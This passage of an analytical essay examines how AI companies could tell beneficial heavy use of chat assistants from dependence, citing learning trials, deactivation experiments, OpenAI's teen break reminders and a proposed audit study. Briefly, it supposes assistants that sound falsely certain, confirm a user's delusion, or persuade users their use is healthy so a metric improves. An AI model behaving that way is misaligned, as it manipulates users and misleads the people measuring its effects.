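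The gap can be much wider. If AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, the same calculation gives 67% for the old work and 200% for the new. A company that multiplies the number of tasks in its logs by the time saved on each is basing its estimate on the new work, so it tends to overstate the benefit.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026) found a similar gap in people's own estimates. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. These figures are self-reports from a far from random sample, and the earlier trial gives good reason to doubt people's sense of speed, but even people who felt much faster didn't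 claim an equal increase in value.

### When the slow part was the point

A student who asks an assistant for the answer to a math problem reaches the goal quickly, but the problem was meant as practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how such use affects learning. According to PsyPost, the researchers ran a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey in fall 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute math sessions. Some students practiced with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

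KQED reports how the two AI groups compared with the students who had no AI:

| | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| ChatGPT with hints only | 127% more | About the same |

If everyone practiced for the same amount of time, the students with ordinary ChatGPT needed about a third less time per correct answer than the students without AI. They did better by time to goal but learned less. Students with the hints-only version did better still by that measure, with the time per correct answer cut by more than half, but they did no better on the test than those who had worked alone.

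*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured time directly in a study of 55 students. On the hardest task, students with AI averaged 5.9 minutes and those without it averaged 11.4. The students without AI then scored higher on two quizzes about what they had done, one of them given later. The difference in quiz scores was statistically significant, but the researchers didn't test the difference in time.

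AI can reduce learning even when it doesn't save time, so speed isn't necessarily the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards but were not significantly faster. The losses were concentrated among those who delegated the work, while those who stayed engaged with it learned more.

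The same review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Most of the harm occurred among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

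These studies agree more on how people use AI than on whether it helps or harms learning overall. But participants chose whether to ask for explanations or solutions, and those who asked for solutions may have been less interested in learning to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but the difference could partly be because people who needed help were more likely to ask for it. The study also found that people performed better with AI than they did once it was gone.

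A defender of time to goal can reply that these studies used the wrong goal. If the student wants to learn, the task is resolved when the student can solve a similar problem alone, rather than when the right answer appears on the screen, and time should be measured to that later point. Ordinary ChatGPT did badly by that standard in the Turkish trial, and time to goal measured this way would have shown it.

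This reply is sound, and an assistant can help people reach such a goal. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on math problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The hints-only students in Turkey gained no such advantage over those who worked alone, so withholding the answer doesn't guarantee learning.

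However, changing the goal makes the measure much harder to collect. The company would have to test people later without the assistant and know which of them wanted to learn. The same request for a spreadsheet formula might come from an accounting student or from someone who will never open a spreadsheet again. A quick answer is best for the second person, and a lesson would waste their time.

Users can also reach a goal sooner because they don't use their own judgment. The man with the insurance claim discovers the false clause only if he spends ten minutes comparing the letter with his policy. If timing stops when he accepts a letter, an assistant that sounds so certain that he skips the comparison will look ten minutes faster than one that tells him to check.

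## Which combination of measures could separate benefit from dependence?

Task resolution and time to goal cannot distinguish people who use an assistant heavily because it helps them from heavy users who would rather stop. But the two groups should differ in other ways that a company can look for.

### Where benefit and dependence should differ

| What to observe | If heavy use is beneficial | If heavy use is dependence |
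|---|---|---|
| Results in the person's life weeks later | Better than similar people manage without the assistant | No better, or worse |
| The person's own wish to use it less | Rare | Common, with failed attempts to cut down |
| The effect of a break | Tasks take longer or don't get done for as long as the break lasts | Discomfort at first, then little loss or even relief |
| What returns are about | Mostly new tasks | Often the same worry or question |
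| Performance without the assistant | As good as before, or better | Worse, in skills the person wanted to keep |

Every row has exceptions. The man with the faulty insurance letter returned with the same task because the assistant had failed him, not because he depended on it. Someone who logs their blood sugar every morning also repeats a task and benefits from it.

A person's own wish to stop is the measure closest to the definition of dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases Reddit posts by people who struggled to stop using chatbots. One had wanted to quit for a long time but kept putting it off. Another often promised to stop for the night, then found that hours had gone by. But some people who should stop may not want to, such as someone whose chatbot keeps confirming a delusion.

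A person can also fit both columns. A programmer might finish more work with an assistant but lose the ability to find bugs without it. Combining the five rows into one score would hide this, so it is better to report each row separately.

### Measuring two things in two ways

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test of construct validity. Researchers measure at least two different things, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same thing should agree even when the methods differ. They should also agree more closely than measures of different things, even when those share a method, because a shared method can create agreement by itself. For example, someone in a good mood may give high marks to every question in a survey.

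A chat company could apply the test to engagement and benefit. One method is to look at a single conversation, which gives its length and whether it resolved the task. The other is to follow the person for a month, which gives their returns and how things turned out for them. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Length | Resolution | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 0.10 | | |
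| Returns | 0.45 | 0.10 | |
| Later outcome | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The two engagement measures, length and returns, correlate at 0.45, and the two benefit measures, resolution and later outcome, correlate at 0.40. No engagement measure correlates above 0.15 with a benefit measure. These numbers pass the test and suggest that engagement and benefit are different things. Returns correlate at least three times as strongly with length as with later outcome, which is evidence against treating them as a sign of benefit.

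If resolution instead correlated at 0.50 with length and only 0.10 with the later outcome, it would fail the test. Perhaps the model that judges transcripts rates long, thorough-looking chats as successful even when they aren't, which would add to the errors such judges already make.

A measure can pass the test and still be inaccurate. With a correlation of 0.40, resolution accounts for only 16% of the variation in later outcomes. The test also can't detect an error that both benefit measures share. If users report the later outcome themselves, someone who has adopted a false belief might count as a success on both measures.

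The correlations could also change when the company changes the product, for example by making the assistant more flattering. A company that runs many A/B tests could address this by calculating how much each tested change affected each of the four measures, then correlating those effects. It would need to measure later outcomes in at least some of the tests.

### Checking back weeks later

Some trials have measured later outcomes. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and US, to set three career goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. Another group first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their work and priorities. The third group talked to Leon, a chatbot career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for an average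 of 22 minutes and 49 messages. The analysis covers the 323 people who passed the attention checks and came back two weeks later.

| | Would recommend the system, asked immediately (0 to 10) | Own rating of progress two weeks later (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in goals | 4.73 | 3.02 |
| Written questions | 5.47 | 3.34 |
| Chatbot | 6.83 | 3.45 |

People who used the chatbot made more progress than those who only typed in their goals, by about a third of a standard deviation. They did not make significantly more progress than those who answered written questions, although they were much more willing to recommend the system. A company that relied on people's first reactions would probably have overestimated the chatbot's advantage over written questions.

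Among the 107 people in the chatbot group, progress had almost no correlation with session length, whether measured in minutes (0.09) or messages (0.01). The margins of error are about 0.2 either way, so a modest link is possible. People with longer sessions tended to feel more accountable for their goals (0.22), and those who exchanged more messages tended to have more specific goals (0.24).

Leon may still have needed more than five minutes. If people with vague goals needed longer chats to get as far as everyone else, the extra minutes could have helped them even though length and progress were unrelated across the group.

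The recommendation score was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.30 with progress across all three groups. But both are ratings by the same person, which is the kind of shared method Campbell and Fiske warned about. The trial also shows how strong such agreement can be. The recommendation score had a correlation of 0.50 with the feeling of accountability measured in the same sitting. That feeling had the same correlation, 0.50, with itself two weeks later. (The chatbot raised both the score and the feeling at first, which explains part of the first correlation.)

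In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured behavior instead of relying on self-reports. In 2023 and 2024, they contacted Reddit users who had posted a comment that software rated as toxic and moderators had removed. They randomly assigned the 893 who agreed to take part to a control group with no conversation or to one of several chatbots that tried to make them think about their behavior online. They compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after.

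The first three chatbots often struck people as condescending, so the researchers built two that were more casual and asked broader questions. Users reflected on their behavior in 34% of conversations, up from 12%, and hostility appeared in 11%, down from 29%. The new invitation may also have attracted different people, which could explain some of the change, but anyone reading the transcripts would have preferred the newer chatbots.

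None of the five chatbots significantly changed how toxic people's comments were or how much they posted. Users who had reflective conversations did not change noticeably more than other users, and hostile conversations made no clear difference either.

Foote and colleagues suggest that some people said what they thought would sound good, while others meant it but didn't follow through. People with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so those who had good conversations may have had little to improve. The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the trial can't rule out small effects. Reducing toxicity is the moderators' goal and not necessarily the user's, although some participants told the chatbot they wanted to change.

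### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can also pay some heavy users, chosen at random, to stop, and see how they do without the assistant.

The model for such experiments is a Facebook trial that Allcott, Gentzkow and other economists published in 2020. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), the researchers compared 580 people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks with 1,081 others. Those who deactivated did more offline, including seeing family and friends, and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment.

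The lasting drop in use fits the habit model from the smartphone experiment, but habit isn't the only explanation. *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) suggests that people may put up with scrolling to get attention from others, which could explain why they keep using something they are happier without. This explanation applies less well to chatbots, which respond to anyone who types.

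*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* used a similar design with 625 American ChatGPT users. Half stopped using AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day, while the researchers blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Having the control group stop for a day makes participants less likely to guess which answers the researchers hope for.

The effects were small. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment. There was no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working, though time spent working doesn't measure how much work people got done.

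This is evidence that using ChatGPT reduced people's contact with others, but not that they depended on it. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. A person can ask ChatGPT instead of a colleague, and see less of the colleague as a result, without craving ChatGPT.

Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, the logs showed no significant difference. People may have overestimated how much they had changed. Or they may have cut down on other assistants, which the ChatGPT logs don't cover.

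The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That probably excluded many who rely on AI for their income and many who can't bear to be without it, so the trial may have missed both the largest benefits and the worst dependence.

A company could learn something about these people by asking what they would charge to give up its product. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asks people to accept or refuse each of several cash offers for giving up Instagram for a month. One respondent in 100 gets a real offer, picked at random from the list, and the researchers pay if that person accepted it and stays off Instagram. Since people's answers don't affect which offer is picked, they have no reason to exaggerate.

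The price people would want to be paid to give up an assistant doesn't by itself separate benefit from dependence, because a translator who earns a living with one and a person who can't sleep without a companion app might both ask for a lot. Asking again after a break from using it would be more informative. If the price drops sharply, habit may explain part of the original price, although the person may also have found a good alternative.

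Discomfort during a break is similarly hard to interpret, because people can miss a useful tool without being addicted to it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants found this frustrating, and one compared it to living without a dishwasher, another to lacking a vehicle.

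Some participants put tasks off until the study was over or accepted lower-quality work, but they also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own. All ten said that using language models had held back their skills, and a junior developer described being unable to catch even a bug. But the study didn't test those skills, and the researchers had selected people who scored as dependent on a questionnaire. Losing coding skill may also not matter for someone like the graduate student who saw no point in learning to code without help.

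A longer break could help separate benefit from dependence. If people miss a useful tool, the inconvenience should last as long as they have tasks for it, whereas a craving should fade. A longer break could also capture effects that take time to appear. In the ChatGPT trial, the difference in social interactions between the groups grew from day to day, so a four-day break might have missed most of it.

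### What a break reminder can show

Break reminders are much less drastic than two weeks without the product. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 2026) gives early results from the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teens chat for more than three hours straight. Users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the chats where a break reminder appeared.

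The average reveals little about the heaviest users. If 980 of 1,000 teens used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other 20 used it for 200 minutes, the average would be 13.8 minutes. Reminders mostly concern those heavier users. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched the teen version in August, the reminder was set to appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

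The company's figures on reminders lack a comparison group, so they don't show how many of these chats would have ended anyway. Suppose that, without a reminder, chats at this point last another 10 minutes on average and are equally likely to end in any minute. Then 39% would end within five minutes, and the reminder would have caused few of the endings. If chats instead last another hour on average, only 8% would end within five minutes without a reminder, and the reminder would be very effective.

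OpenAI could test the reminder's effect by delaying it by 15 minutes in a random half of eligible chats and comparing the two groups during those 15 minutes. It could also compare total use over the rest of the day, since a teen might take a ten-minute break and then chat until midnight.

Even if a reminder made teens' chats much shorter, that wouldn't show that they benefit from it. Some might lose their train of thought in the middle of an essay. Under the two-sided model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a reminder that works well suggests that the preceding hour and a half did teens little good. Asking them the next day whether they were glad they had stopped would help to distinguish these cases.

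InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that over 80% of teens with sessions longer than three hours had made at least one request related to learning. A long session can easily meet this criterion. If only 3% of messages were about learning, scattered at random, about 84% of 60-message sessions would contain at least one.

OpenAI's more relevant aim is to keep ChatGPT from becoming a substitute for teens' real-world relationships. To check this, OpenAI would have to ask how much time teens spend with other people, as the ChatGPT deactivation trial did with adults.

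### A study a company could run

A company, or an outside auditor working with it, could combine these methods in one study:

1. Recruit a random sample of users, with extra heavy users. Ask what they want from the assistant, how much they would like to use it and which skills they want to keep. Test one of those skills without the assistant.
2. For a month, record conversation length and returns, and label each return as a new task or an old one. Have people check a sample of the labels.
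3. Ask what became of a few specific tasks, and check the answers where possible, for example with the insurer's letter.
4. Pay a random half of the sample to stop for two weeks, while the others stop for one day. Compare their work, mood and social lives, and test the same skill again at the end.
5. Produce a table of correlations like the one above, separately for heavy users, and report how many people did badly as well as the averages.

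The study would need about 3,100 people in total for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. If people's starting scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the starting scores cuts this to about 1,600. Paying half of the 1,600 to stop for two weeks, at $40 a week each, would cost $64,000, which any large AI company could afford. Staff time and the follow-up would probably cost more than these payments.

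Privacy is a harder problem because the study would link people's chats to their jobs, health and friendships, which would require their explicit consent. The people with the most to hide may well refuse, including those embarrassed by how much they use a companion app. The company could reduce the privacy risk by labeling chats automatically and giving the auditor only the labels and counts. An auditor without the company's help could ask volunteers to share their usage data, as the ChatGPT trial did, but would get a less representative sample.

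Self-reports would remain a weak point, especially for mood and loneliness, which have no outside check. Programmers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the proposed study should use timings and test results wherever it can. Labels have errors too. For example, a model might count a reworded version of the same worry as a new task.

Averages would also hide rare harms. Suppose an assistant seriously harms one user in 1,000. A random sample of 1,600 users has a 20% chance of including nobody who was harmed, and even if it includes one or two, the average will barely change. Yet among 10 million users, the assistant would seriously harm 10,000. Finding them requires other methods, such as complaint channels, interviews and searches of the logs for known warning signs.

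Auditors can also use test accounts to study rare situations. The nonprofit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen teen accounts, used them to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Such tests can show how a product behaves in an emergency, but they can't measure how many real users are in one.

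Any of these measures could stop working once a company makes it a target. A team that has to raise the share of return visits that involve new tasks could have the assistant end every chat by suggesting another task. A team that has to improve later outcomes could steer people toward easy tasks, or follow up mainly with those who seemed pleased. Fewer people could say they want to use the assistant less because the assistant has persuaded them that their use is healthy.

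Several measures are harder to game than one, since a trick that improves one may not improve the others. The company could also use the full study only for occasional audits instead of rewarding teams for its results. An auditor could keep some of the questions and skill tests secret until the study begins, then check whether they show the same improvement as the measures the company had been trying to improve.
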